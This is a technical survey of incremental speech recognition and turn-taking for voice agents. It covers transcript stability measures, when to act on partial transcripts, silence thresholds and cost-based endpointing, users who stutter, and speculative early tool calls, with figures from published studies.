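Published figures for edit overhead are not always comparable. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition in an Incremental Setting* (Whetten, Imtiaz and Kennington, 2023) counts only the revocations as overhead, so its formula gives 4/11 for the same example. If the final transcript has N words and the recogniser revoked R words on the way, it must have added N + R words, which makes N + 2R edits in total. Baumann's overhead is therefore 2R/(N + 2R), and Whetten's is half that, R/(N + 2R).

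### What waiting costs

Baumann and colleagues tested the recogniser Sphinx-4 on 85 short recordings of two German speakers saying sentences typical of puzzle instructions. Of the recogniser's edits to its partial transcripts, 90.5% were spurious. A program that reacted to every edit would have had to recompute its results ten times on average.

Most of the wrong words disappeared quickly. The recogniser got 58.6% of words right immediately, and 90% of words had a correction time of 320 milliseconds or less. Baumann and colleagues conclude from this that a correct word that has survived for 320 milliseconds is 90% certain to stay, and one that has survived for 550 milliseconds is 95% certain to stay. These figures cover only words that appeared in the final transcript. The real certainty may be lower for an agent, which has to act before the final transcript is available.

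They tried two remedies. One was to wait for more audio by ignoring the recogniser's output for the most recent stretch of sound, where most revisions occur. If that stretch is half a second long, every word arrives about half a second later, including the majority that were correct from the start.

The other remedy is to hold back each edit until the recogniser has produced it several times in a row. Suppose the threshold in the counting example is two. "An", "ein" and "zwar" last for one step each, so the next module never receives them. It receives "eins" at step 7, "zwei" at step 10 and "drei" at step 13, and the edit overhead drops from 73% to zero.

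On the real recordings, holding back edits required much less delay than waiting for more audio. It reduced the edit overhead to 50% with a delay of 110 milliseconds and to 10% with 320 milliseconds, compared with 530 and 1,150 milliseconds for waiting. But holding back edits delays some words more than others, because a correct word's count restarts whenever a wrong word briefly replaces it. That is why "zwei" arrives three steps after it first appeared, while "eins" arrives after one.

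A system that cannot revise has to wait longer. Baumann and colleagues calculated the errors that would remain if a system waited for a fixed amount of audio and then committed to each word permanently. The best compromise was a wait of about 800 milliseconds. Even fairly long waits left more errors than the recogniser made with the complete recording, when it got 18.8% of words wrong.

McGraw and Gruenstein found a similar advantage for holding back in Google's voice search and dictation on Android phones. They trained a model to estimate, for each word, the probability that the transcript up to and including that word would stay the same in all later outputs. Training needs no human transcripts because the recogniser's later output shows whether the text changed. A word's age, meaning how long it had survived in the transcript, was a better predictor than the amount of audio that had followed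 it. A word spoken a second ago may have only just entered the transcript, and such a word may well change again.

Adding about 2,000 other features to age improved the estimates for short search queries but barely improved them for dictated messages. Köhn likewise concludes that sophisticated estimates are only slightly better than a simple rule based on age. An estimate for each word is still useful because a program can choose its own threshold and wait longer where a wrong word would have serious consequences.

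### Stable words can still be wrong

A recogniser can output the wrong word and never change it. *Stability and Accuracy in Incremental Speech Recognition* (Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues, 2011) measured how often this happens in calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line. The paper counts a partial transcript as stable if the final transcript begins with it, and as accurate if the caller's actual words begin with it. "Leaving from Hills" is unstable if the recogniser later changes it to "leaving from Pittsburgh".

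Their recogniser keeps a *lattice*, a network of all the word sequences that it still considers possible. They compared several rules for when to output a partial transcript:

- *Basic* outputs the most probable sequence, checking every 30 milliseconds.
- *Terminal* does so only where the language model expects that the phrase could end.
- *Immortal* waits until all paths in the lattice meet at one point. Later sound can no longer change anything before that point.
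- The combined rule uses an immortal partial if there is one and otherwise a terminal one.

The results below are for the recogniser that allowed callers to use any sentence, tested on 42,620 utterances.

| Rule | Partials per utterance | Stable | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.6 | 7% | 5% |
| Terminal | 6.2 | 37% | 24% |
| Immortal | 0.55 | 100%, by design | 55% |
| Combined | 6.7 | 40% | 26% |

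Immortal partials cannot change, but 45% of them were wrong. They were also rare, so the combined rule was only slightly more stable than the terminal rule. When the recogniser had to choose from a fixed list of streets and neighbourhoods, more than 90% of immortal partials were accurate. A guarantee that a word will not change is therefore much more useful when the recognition task is easy.

Selfridge and colleagues recommend estimating stability and accuracy separately, because they call for different responses. If a partial transcript is unstable, the agent can wait for a revision. If it is stable but probably wrong, no revision is coming, and the agent could interrupt and ask the caller to start again.

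Improving accuracy can also make a transcript less stable. Whetten and colleagues compared six recognisers on 5.4 hours of English from the LibriSpeech collection. They ran one of them, Meta's Wav2Vec, both on short overlapping pieces of audio and on everything since the start of the recording. Using all the audio reduced the word error rate from 10.6% to 4.0% but raised the edit overhead, by their formula, from 1.1% to 9.3%. Google's cloud service had the highest overhead, 27.9%, which is about 56% by Baumann's formula.

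Whetten and colleagues also propose *revokes per second* as a single measure of speed and stability. The measure is flawed because it uses the recogniser's computing time instead of the length of the speech, so a slower recogniser gets a better score for the same number of revocations. PocketSphinx and one set-up of DeepSpeech had nearly the same edit overhead, 1.4% and 1.3%. But PocketSphinx took 0.105 seconds per word and scored 0.178 revokes per second, while DeepSpeech took 1.44 seconds per word and scored 0.012. The number of revocations per word would be more useful for choosing an agent's recogniser.

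### Accepting what successive outputs share

The recogniser Whisper works on complete recordings. To use it on live speech, a program can run Whisper repeatedly on the growing audio, but the program then needs a rule for which part of the output to trust. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (2023) uses *local agreement*, a rule that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The program accepts the longest beginning that the last n outputs share. Liu and colleagues found that n = 2 worked best.

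The rule resembles Baumann's holding back, except that accepted words are final. It is also a test of age, since a word must survive from the first of the n outputs to the last. How strict the test is depends on the time between outputs, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. The user says "I have two cats", and the recogniser produces an output every 80 milliseconds:

| Time | Output |
|---|---|
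| 0.40 s | I have |
| 0.48 s and 0.56 s | I have to |
| 0.64 s and 0.72 s | I have too |
| 0.80 s and 0.88 s | I have two |
| 0.96 s | I have two cats. |

With n = 2, the program would accept "to" at 0.56 seconds and could never correct it. With n = 3, it would accept "two" at 0.96 seconds, 160 milliseconds after the word first appeared. If the outputs were a second apart, even n = 2 would require a word to stay unchanged for a second.

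In practice the rule adds more than a second of delay. In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) describe their own system for Apple devices, which gives developers both provisional and confirmed text. Provisional words appeared on average 0.45 seconds after the user said them, and confirmed words after about 1.7 seconds. Confirmed text from OpenAI and Deepgram took about as long. A service from Fireworks matched WhisperKit's speed for provisional text but made about ten times as many corrections, so the delay of provisional text is not very informative without a count of corrections.

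Local agreement is more accurate than always waiting for a fixed amount of audio, according to *MFLA* (2025), because comparing successive outputs filters out some errors. But *Simul-Whisper* (2024) reports that local agreement often adds or drops words at the ends of sentences, possibly because of how the program cuts the audio after a full stop. Errors there are a problem in spoken requests, which often end with a date or a destination.

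Some systems relax the rule so that trivial differences don't delay a word. *WhisperPipe* (Ramezani, Giahi and colleagues, 2026) treats two words as matching if their spelling similarity score is at least 0.6 by default. The score is 1 minus the ratio of letter changes to the length of the longer word. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" differ by two changes, and the longer word has eight letters, so they score 0.75 and count as a match. An imperfect match requires one more confirmation, but WhisperPipe uses the same loose comparison for that too. This may be acceptable for captions, but an agent that books tables needs a stricter rule. The voice agent in *Voice-Light* (2026) keeps a prepared response if only capitals, spaces, apostrophes or other punctuation change, and discards it if any word changes.

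### Recognisers in 2026

Recent recognisers revise far less than the one from 2009. Baumann's 90.5% works out at roughly 480 revocations per 100 words. In *Alignment-Path Distillation from Non-streaming ASR-LLMs for Streaming Speech Recognition*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a recogniser built on a language model. These versions revised between 2.5 and 4.0 words (or Chinese characters) per 100 in the final transcript, and their average delay was 124 to 132 milliseconds after the end of each word.

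Part of that difference comes from how it was measured. The newer recogniser takes in audio in 240-millisecond pieces, so it has fewer chances to revise than Sphinx-4, which updated its output after every short frame of sound. Jia and colleagues also ignore changes that only complete a word, such as "pick" becoming "picked".

Streaming also made the transcripts less accurate, which the low number of revisions does not show. The most accurate streaming version got 7.80% of words and characters wrong, compared with 3.99% for a model that received the whole recording. Most of the harm from early output was therefore in words that stayed wrong. The most accurate streaming version revised 3.18 words per 100, while a slightly less accurate one revised 2.49.

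Huang and colleagues trained a recogniser that never revises its output. They started with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which normally works on complete recordings, and ran it on the first 80 milliseconds of each training recording, then the first 160, and so on. They compared these outputs with the one for the full recording to find which early text would last. They then trained the model to output only text that would last, and to output a "wait" token when the next word was still uncertain. In the example with the cats, it should stop after "I have" until it has heard enough to write "two".

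The new model had an average error rate of 5.76% on 13 English and Chinese test sets when it received audio in 160-millisecond pieces. The original model's error rate was 5.15% with complete recordings and 21.01% with the same short pieces. Two unnamed commercial services, which may revise their text, had error rates of 6.01% and 6.23%. The new model holds back its latest token to reach 5.76%. Without this delay, its error rate is 6.40%, but the text arrives a few tenths of a second sooner. With 80-millisecond pieces and nothing held back, the average lag was under half a second, excluding computing and network time.

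With a recogniser like this, an agent doesn't have to undo work because of a revised transcript. But about one word in 17 is still wrong, and the agent will never receive a revocation for those words.

Other current recognisers still revise their transcripts. The recogniser described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) outputs provisional text while the user speaks, then processes the complete utterance after the endpoint and updates the transcript. An agent that acted on the provisional text has to check its calls against the updated version, because a word can change even after the user has stopped talking.

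### When the words stay but the request changes

None of these methods helps when the user switches from Rome on June 1 to Milan on June 3. A perfect recogniser adds the 16 words of that request and revokes none, so the edit overhead is zero. In the timings used earlier, "Rome" appears at 1.3 seconds and "no, wait" at 3.1, so "Rome" has been stable for 1.8 seconds by then, longer than any of the delays above. A model trained to estimate stability would correctly rate "Rome" as very stable, because the word stays in the final transcript.

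The transcript must at least preserve the user's correction. In *A comprehensive evaluation of incremental speech recognition and diarization for conversational AI*, Addlesee, Yu and Eshghi (2020) rated Microsoft's recogniser the best of those they tested and noted that it keeps disfluent material. If a recogniser removed "no, wait", the agent would receive "to Rome on June first to Milan on June third", which could be a request for a trip with two stops.

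Developers can also measure stability in the interpretation of the words. *Evaluation and Optimisation of Incremental Processors* (Baumann, Buß and Schlangen, 2011) extended the measures to other incremental components, and *RASSG* waits for tool arguments to become stable before it launches a call. The user's correction does show up at this level. The interpreter adds Rome, revokes it and adds Milan, then does the same with the dates, so four of its six edits are spurious. But it can revise only after hearing the correction, and by then the search for Rome may already be running. Xu and colleagues call a correction that arrives once reasoning has begun the harder case.

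## Judging whether the user has finished speaking

The surest way to avoid a search for flights to Rome is to wait until the user has finished, but the agent has to work out when that is. The simplest method is a silence threshold. A *voice activity detector*, a small program that distinguishes speech from other sound, detects when speech stops, and the system places the endpoint once the silence has lasted a fixed time.

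Ekstedt and Skantze point out in *Voice Activity Projection* (2022) that pauses within a turn are often longer than the silences between turns. Waiting for a set length of silence therefore doesn't work well as a way to judge whether the user has finished.

### The cost of a fixed threshold

Suppose 100 people each make one request and pause once in the middle of it, and a human listener replies to each request after it is complete. The numbers below are invented.

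| Silence threshold | Requests cut off at the pause | Human replies that have begun by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 65 | 60 |
| 0.5 s | 45 | 80 |
| 0.75 s | 27 | 90 |
| 1.0 s | 15 | 95 |
| 1.5 s | 5 | 98 |

The threshold also delays the reply to every complete request, on top of the time the agent needs for any other work. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds saves each user half a second but interrupts another 30 people. Raising it helps less as it gets longer. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 seconds prevents 18 interruptions and adds a quarter of a second, while going from 1.0 to 1.5 prevents only 10 and adds half a second. With a threshold of one second, the agent still interrupts 15 people and is slower than 95 of the 100 human replies.

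Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured pauses in six Turkish video calls totalling just under two hours. The median pause within a turn was half a second, but some were much longer. To interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses within turns, an agent would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn.

### How a false endpoint gets past a safeguard

Designers can tell an agent to delay bookings, payments and other state-changing actions until the user's turn ends. This protects the user only if the system correctly detects when the turn ends.

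Suppose the user in the earlier example pauses for a second between "Cancel my order" and "unless it has already shipped". With a threshold of 0.75 seconds, the system places the endpoint after "order". The transcript is correct, the sentence is complete, and the rule about waiting no longer applies, so the agent cancels the order. The system then treats the rest of the sentence as a new request. In the agent's log, the cancellation correctly follows an endpoint, so a reviewer would need the recording to discover that the user was still speaking.

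Some cut-offs do less harm because what the agent has heard is obviously incomplete. In a sample call from *τ-Voice*, a caller is spelling her surname, Patel, and the agent starts talking after the "P". It then asks for the rest of the name and finds her account once she has spelled it. But if a user says "Transfer two hundred" and pauses before "and fifty", the agent can't tell from the words that the amount is incomplete.

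An agent can also mistake a *backchannel*, a short sound such as "mm-hmm" that means "go on", for a turn. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tests how agents respond when the other party makes these sounds. One error it looks for is taking an "ok" of this kind as acceptance of the price.

### Weighing an interruption against a longer wait

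A fixed threshold treats every silence the same, but a pause after "yes" means something different from a pause after "I want to go to". *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison of costs.

Their model has six states, which describe who has a claim to speak, or "holds the floor". Either the user or the system holds it alone, both claim it, or neither does. The last two cases are each split into two states, depending on who held the floor before. The states refer to what people intend, so a user who stops to think mid-sentence still holds the floor. The system cannot observe intentions directly, so it has to estimate a probability.

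To place an endpoint, the system only has to choose between waiting and speaking. If P is the probability that the user has finished and t is the length of the silence so far, the expected costs are:

- speaking: (1 − P) × the cost of interrupting
- waiting: P × t × the cost per millisecond of silence

The system speaks as soon as waiting becomes worse than speaking. P, the probability that the user has finished, rises during a silence because a longer silence is less likely to be a mere pause. Raux and Eskenazi assume that pause lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which gives P = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−t/m)), where p is the estimate at the start of the silence and t is the time since then.

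In their live test, an interruption cost 5,000 and each millisecond of silence cost 1. With those costs, an invented mean pause of 500 milliseconds, and a user who is equally likely to have finished or not (p = 0.5), the calculation runs as follows:

| Silence so far | P | Cost of waiting | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.65 | 194 | 1,772 |
| 600 ms | 0.77 | 461 | 1,157 |
| 900 ms | 0.86 | 772 | 709 |

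The system waits about 870 milliseconds, the point at which waiting longer becomes worse than risking an interruption. This wait depends on p, the probability that the user has finished speaking. If the user has just said "yes" to a yes/no question and p is 0.9, the system waits about 300 milliseconds. If the user has stopped after "I want to go to" and p is 0.2, it waits about 1,350 milliseconds.

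The system computed the estimate p from the dialogue state and the partial transcript. The most informative feature was a language-model score of how likely the words were to be complete. A second estimate, updated while the user was still talking, let the system place 30% to 40% of endpoints before the detector registered a pause.

Raux and Eskenazi tested the model on a telephone line for bus information. On recorded calls, when both methods interrupted 5% of the time, the model's delay was 40% shorter than that of a fixed threshold. They then ran it live for ten days, with 171 dialogues under the model and 148 under a fixed threshold of 555 milliseconds. The model reduced the average delay by 193 milliseconds. Interruptions fell by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

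That recogniser is long out of date, but the cost comparison is still useful. Raux and Eskenazi gave every interruption the same cost, though they acknowledged that the cost might depend on what the user has already said. For an agent with tools, it should also depend on what the agent will do next, since a premature answer about the weather does much less harm than a premature payment.

### Predicting the next two seconds

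Ekstedt and Skantze trained a model to predict when each of two speakers will talk during the next two seconds. They divide the two seconds into periods of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds, with the shorter periods first because the near future is easier to predict. Each speaker is either talking or silent in each period, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and the model gives a probability for each one. The training data doesn't need manual labels, because the recordings show who spoke in the following two seconds.

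During a silence, the system adds up the probabilities of the patterns in which the same speaker resumes and compares the total with that for the patterns in which the other speaker takes over. Because it predicts whole patterns, it can also predict that the listener will say "mm-hmm" and the speaker will carry on. An agent that predicts this should not give up its turn.

Ekstedt and Skantze trained and tested the model on Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations. The task was to predict who would speak next after only 50 to 150 milliseconds of silence. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.899 out of 1. But always guessing that the same speaker would continue scored 0.843, because most of the silences were pauses. The model scored only 0.510 on changes of speaker alone, which an agent needs to detect. Predicting whole patterns improved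 the forecasts of backchannels and upcoming changes of speaker, but made no significant difference to predicting who would speak after a silence.

The model learned from sound without any explicit description of melody or rhythm. Ekstedt and Skantze altered the speech signal in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* (2022) and showed that such models still learn to use these cues. More recently, *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) applies the same 256 patterns to robots.

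People are still better than turn-taking systems at judging when a speaker is about to finish. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 30 hours of hand-labelled conversation. When the speakers changed smoothly, the listener typically began speaking 151 milliseconds before the other person's turn ended. No system could respond that early without too many false alarms.

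### What the words add

A language model can also estimate from the transcript whether a sentence seems complete. One way is to add a speaker-change token to the model's vocabulary, train the model on dialogues, and read the token's probability after each word.

Bayrak and colleagues tested a trained model of this kind for Turkish, along with an untrained language model and a detector that the company LiveKit supplies for voice agents. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a real turn end gets a higher score than a pause, so guessing gives 0.5. At moments when someone had just stopped speaking, the trained model had an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for the untrained one and 0.537 for LiveKit's detector.

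Bayrak and colleagues scored the trained model after every word and found an AUC of 0.783. Most words are in the middle of a phrase, where it is easy to tell that more will follow. An agent that uses its detector only during silences never encounters these easy cases, so developers comparing detectors should look for scores measured during silences.

Turkish puts the verb last, and the verb's ending provides much of the evidence that a sentence is over. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) reports that shortening the last word of each turn to four letters made the detector 32% to 44% less precise, whereas shortening a word in the middle of a sentence hardly mattered. But people often pause after a complete clause and then go on. The words before the pause are the same as if they had finished, so even a detector that read them perfectly couldn't tell from the words alone whether the speaker was done.

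In a simulation, adding the trained model to a silence threshold saved about 0.09 seconds per turn at the same rate of interruptions. Timing information, such as how long the speaker had been talking, worked about as well as the words, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. These results come from six speakers in free conversation. Words were more useful on the bus line, probably because the system had often just asked a question and could recognise a complete answer.

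### Making the endpoint reversible

An agent doesn't have to be certain that the user has finished if it can still take back its decision. *An Incremental Turn-Taking Model with Active System Barge-in for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Zhao, Black and Eskenazi, 2015) uses two pause thresholds instead of one. The system tries to reply after a short pause, such as 100 milliseconds, but drops the reply if the user speaks again before the pause reaches a longer threshold, such as one second. Often the system has not yet produced any sound, though the user may sometimes hear a false start.

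They tried this on the same Pittsburgh bus information line and compared 565 dialogues from December 2014 with 773 from November, when the line used an older detector. False cut-ins fell by 37.1%, the response delay fell by 32.5%, and task success was 7.5% higher. However, callers may have differed between the two months, and the count of cut-ins covered only interrupted utterances that resumed within half a second, so it missed interruptions at longer pauses.

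Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which did not contribute to the 37.1%, to train the system to interrupt callers when further listening would do more harm than good. For example, when one caller said "To Forbes, you know, at Squirrel Hill", the recogniser got "To Forbes" right but turned the rest into other street names. After each partial transcript, the learned policy chooses whether to stop the caller. Its reward for stopping is −1 + (E − 1)c − w, where c and w are the numbers of correctly and wrongly recognised details, and E is the average number of turns needed to get one detail. If E is 3, stopping with one correct detail earns 1 point, and stopping with one wrong detail loses 2. In a simulation, this policy raised the average reward by 27.7%. It suits a system that confirms every detail with the caller, as this one did, but it would be risky for an agent that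 acts at once.

*Voice-Light*, published in September 2026, applies reversible replies to a modern cascade. It starts preparing a reply after 80 to 160 milliseconds of silence, but withholds the text and audio until it has decided that the turn is over and confirmed that the user's words are unchanged in the final transcript.

The developer, Bertil Braun, hoped that a small neural network could use features from the speech recogniser to decide when a turn was over. After training on synthetic conversations, the network had an AUC of 0.93 on other synthetic speech but 0.56 on real conversations. Training on real conversations raised the latter only to 0.60.

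An earlier version of the network also performed worse than a simple silence rule on 1,673 silences from real conversations. The silence rule recognised 95.60% of turn ends before an 800-millisecond time limit, while the network recognised 12.53%. Each method mistook one of the 37 pauses in the test for a turn end. With so few pauses, this 2.70% error rate is very uncertain (exact 95% confidence interval about 0.1% to 14%). The network's low rate also mostly reflects how rarely it made a decision. *Voice-Light* therefore keeps timing rules alongside the network.

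In live use by one person, the median time from the end of speech to the first sound of the reply was 758 milliseconds over 36 turns. Of the 13 turns with a detailed log, the nine that used a reply prepared in advance had a median of 667 milliseconds, and the other four had a median of 1,513 milliseconds. Some of that difference may be because turns with a stable transcript are also easier in other ways.

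### Turn-taking in customer-service calls

*τ-Voice* tests whether agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI can take turns properly while carrying out 278 tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. A language model plays the caller and speaks through a speech synthesiser. The simulation exchanges audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so both sides can talk at once. In the "clean" calls, callers have American accents and there is no noise or interruption. The "realistic" calls add other accents, background noise, dropped audio, coughs, backchannels, remarks to other people in the room, and interruptions by the caller.

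| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 user turns, clean | 7 | 1 | 44 |
| Interruptions per 100 user turns, realistic | 21 | 14 | 84 |
| User turns answered, realistic | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Delay before the reply, realistic | 1.43 s | 1.39 s | 1.15 s |
| Backchannels correctly ignored | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Tasks completed, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |

xAI's agent replied about a quarter of a second sooner than the others, but it cut in on callers at least four times as often. OpenAI's interrupted least and answered every turn, but it also stopped talking at almost every "mm-hmm". Low interruption rates alone therefore don't show that an agent understands whose turn it is.

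The agent that interrupted most also completed the most tasks, possibly because the simulated callers made interruptions less harmful than they would be with real callers. *τ-Voice* acknowledges that its callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories, so they can supply whatever the agent missed. In the shop tasks, the agent also had to list the details of any change and get a "yes" before making it, which gave the caller another chance to finish a request that had been cut short.

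Adding awkward turn-taking by the caller (coughs, backchannels, side remarks and interruptions) to otherwise clean shop calls lowered Google's completion rate from 45% to 33% and OpenAI's from 71% to 57%. xAI's rose from 48% to 52%, but with 114 tasks that difference could be chance.

### Who gets cut off

Some people pause far more than others, so a detector with a low average error rate can still cut them off often. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, studied this problem at Apple with people who stutter. Their endpoint detector used both the length of the silence and cues from the recogniser, and its threshold was set to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. Among 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% of utterances, and for seven of them it cut off more than half.

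People who had more *blocks*, in which speech stops and the next sound won't come, were cut off more often. Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold to values they had chosen using recordings from other people who stutter.

| Threshold chosen for | Utterances cut off | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
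| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The threshold for a moderate stutter gives this group the same protection that other users already have, but it adds 1.7 seconds to the typical wait. Few people who don't need the longer wait would want it, so Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose a setting. An agent could prepare its reply privately during the extra time, as *Voice-Light* does. That would keep the agent's own work from adding to the delay, but it wouldn't shorten the extra wait.

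Devices can avoid this problem by listening for as long as the user holds a button. In a survey of 61 people who stutter by the same team, 27 had a device with such a button, and nearly all of them found it useful. Being cut off can also make it more likely to happen again. One respondent wrote of a smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

In a survey in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% of people who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools, and those who did complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. A company that tunes its threshold on recordings from its current customers will therefore have too few recordings of the people it cuts off most. Lea and colleagues expect that waiting longer before ending a turn could also help some people with Parkinson's disease,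 or with aphasia, who may need longer to find a word.

There is much less evidence on second-language speakers. They may well pause more to search for words, but neither Lea and colleagues nor *τ-Voice* measured how often systems cut them off. *τ-Voice* found that accents alone reduced xAI's completion rate on the shop tasks from 48% to 30%, OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, and Google's only from 45% to 44%. However, those accents were produced by a speech synthesiser, and the losses could result from misheard words as much as from false endpoints. It would be useful to record real second-language speakers and report the share of their requests that each system cuts off, along with its response delay.

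### Requests split over several messages

In typed chat, the user presses a key to send each message, so the agent doesn't have to judge from silence when a message has ended. But it can still mistake part of a request for the whole. A user might send "Cancel my order", then "the blue jacket", then "keep the shoes". An agent that acts on the first message cancels the whole order, as a voice agent would if it decided too early that the user had finished speaking.

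A chat agent could wait a few seconds after each message and restart the count if another arrives. Like a silence threshold, this also delays the reply to users who write the whole request in one message. The wait has to be longer than in speech, because typing even a short addition takes several seconds. If the chat program reports that the user is typing, the agent can treat that as a sign that more is coming, as a voice agent does with renewed speech. This signal doesn't help when the user has stopped typing to look up an order number.

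## Deciding whether enough has been heard to start

Even a perfect endpoint detector would often make an agent wait longer than necessary. If a user says, "Find me a flight to Milan on June third, my sister's getting married", the agent can start a flight search after "third", but the endpoint comes only after the remark about the wedding and some silence. Peng and colleagues call the earlier moment the *earliest actionable point*, when the user's words first determine which tool to call and every argument it requires.

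The time saved by starting early depends on the order of the words. "For my sister's wedding on June third, I need a flight to Milan" contains the same details, but the city comes last, so an early start saves only the silence that follows. In the example with two corrections, the agent has a city and a date at 2.3 seconds, but both are wrong. It has the correct ones only at 5.2 seconds, 0.8 seconds before the endpoint.

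### Predicting that more words won't help

In *Can I finish?* (2009), DeVault, Sagae and Traum trained a system to recognise when further listening would not improve its understanding. They gave a fuller account in *Incremental Interpretation and Prediction of Utterance Meaning for Interactive Dialogue* (2011). The system was a training simulation in which the user plays a US Army captain and negotiates with two virtual characters about moving a medical clinic. It matched each utterance to one of 136 possible meanings, such as an offer to deliver power generators. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 54%, so even with complete utterances the system's F-score for the details of the meaning was only 0.76 out of 1.

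DeVault and colleagues trained ten models to interpret unfinished utterances, one for each length from one to ten words. After four words, the model for that length scored 0.67, compared with 0.58 for a model trained only on complete utterances. After five words, the scores were 0.71 and 0.66. But roughly half of the utterances had five words or fewer, so in many cases the utterance was already complete.

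They then trained a classifier to judge each partial transcript. They ran 449 utterances through the recogniser, which produced a new result every 200 milliseconds, and marked whether the interpretation at each point was already at least as good as the one at the end. The classifier learned to predict this from the number of results and words so far, the most probable meaning, its probability, and how evenly the probability was spread over the alternatives. One utterance, "Elder, do you agree to move the clinic downtown?", went like this:

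| Time | Partial transcript | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | elder do you | 0.83 |
| 1.2 s | elder to you d | 0.50 |
| 1.8 s | elder do you agree to move the | 0.91 |
| 2.2 s | elder do you agree to move the clinic to | 0.83 |
| 2.8 s | elder do you agree to move the clinic downtown | 0.91 |

The classifier correctly gave its first "yes" at 1.8 seconds, a second before the end. The interpretation then got worse for a while because the recogniser had processed only the first part of "downtown".

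The classifier output "yes" at some point in 356 of the 449 utterances, with an average of 1.6 seconds of speech still to come. Of its "yes" outputs, 88% were correct (precision), but it identified only 52% of the partial transcripts that were already good enough (recall).

The 88% is too high an estimate for an agent that acts on the first "yes". It covers every partial transcript, including the last one of each utterance, where "yes" is always right. The published percentages imply that at the first "yes", the interpretation was worse than the final one in 99 of the 356 utterances, or 28%. In 38 of these, the early interpretation was completely wrong and the final one was perfect. In another 35 utterances, the early interpretation was better than the final one.

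A "yes" also doesn't mean the interpretation is correct, since the system may have misheard so much that more words won't improve it. When DeVault and colleagues let one of the characters finish the user's sentences, only 103 of its 190 completions came from a fully correct interpretation. After "we can provide", for instance, the character predicted "a vehicle", but the user went on to offer "a well for the village".

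An agent therefore needs a separate estimate of whether its interpretation is right, as it does with a stable transcript. *Detecting the Status of a Predictive Incremental Speech Understanding Model* (2011), by the same team, explores how a system might respond, such as by acknowledging the user or interrupting with a clarification question.

### Acting on the beginning of a request

A request that needs several tools can have several points at which the agent has heard enough to act. *Online Semantic Parsing for Latency Reduction in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhou, Eisner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Add a pool party with Barack Obama for tomorrow at 9:00 AM". The agent can look up Obama in the user's contacts as soon as it hears his name, before it hears when the party is.

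One system predicts a program for the complete request after each word. It then runs the parts whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, except for any that change something outside the system. After "What is my", it predicts a request for the user's next calendar event, but with low probability. After "What is my supervisor", it predicts the right program before the user has added "'s name". In one version, a model trained on the beginnings of requests predicts the program directly. In the other, a language model first completes the sentence, and a second model turns the result into a program.

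In simulations on two large collections of assistant requests, starting tool calls before the user had finished reduced the wait after the end of the request by 30% to 63%. The size of the reduction depended on how long the tools took and how many unnecessary calls the designer would accept. The requests needed about two slow calls each, and in one analysis the threshold allowed three unnecessary calls on top of those. The real gains would probably be smaller, because the simulations used text without recognition errors and assumed that the predictions took no time.

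Zhou and colleagues point out that one threshold for all calls is not ideal. Some wrong calls waste more work than others, and a fast call can often start later without delaying the answer.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* uses a simpler predictor that runs on a phone. It checks the partial transcript after the first six words, after every five words from then on, and whenever the user pauses for more than 300 milliseconds. Each time, it splits the text into clauses at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "then", and uses rules to look for requests that need a web search.

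In the flight request with two corrections, the word counts would trigger checks at "Rome", "wait" and "third". At "Rome" the user hasn't given a date yet, and "wait" is in the middle of a correction. Only "third" is an actionable point, and by then the user has finished speaking. Counting words takes little computation, but it is a poor way to judge whether a request is ready to act on.

The developers tested the predictor with synthetic speech on a Samsung phone, adding one component at a time:

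| Version | Median wait | Mean wait | Unused early searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early searches | 5.79 s | 6.69 s | 0 |
| Early searches only | 6.03 s | 6.42 s | 47 |
| Results available if the language model asks for them | 6.05 s | 6.53 s | 38 |
| Results placed in the model's prompt | 5.72 s | 6.17 s | 6 |
| Both ways of using the results | 4.60 s | 5.99 s | 5 |

Searching early saved little time if the language model still had to decide for itself whether to search. Giving the model the search results before it started reduced the mean time the most. The complete system reduced the median time by 21% and the mean by 10%.

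The developers also wrote 24 requests with corrections, retractions and changes of topic. The predictor launched 21 early searches for these, all of them useless. The harm was limited to unnecessary network traffic because the predictor could only search, and the final answers usually did not use the outdated results.

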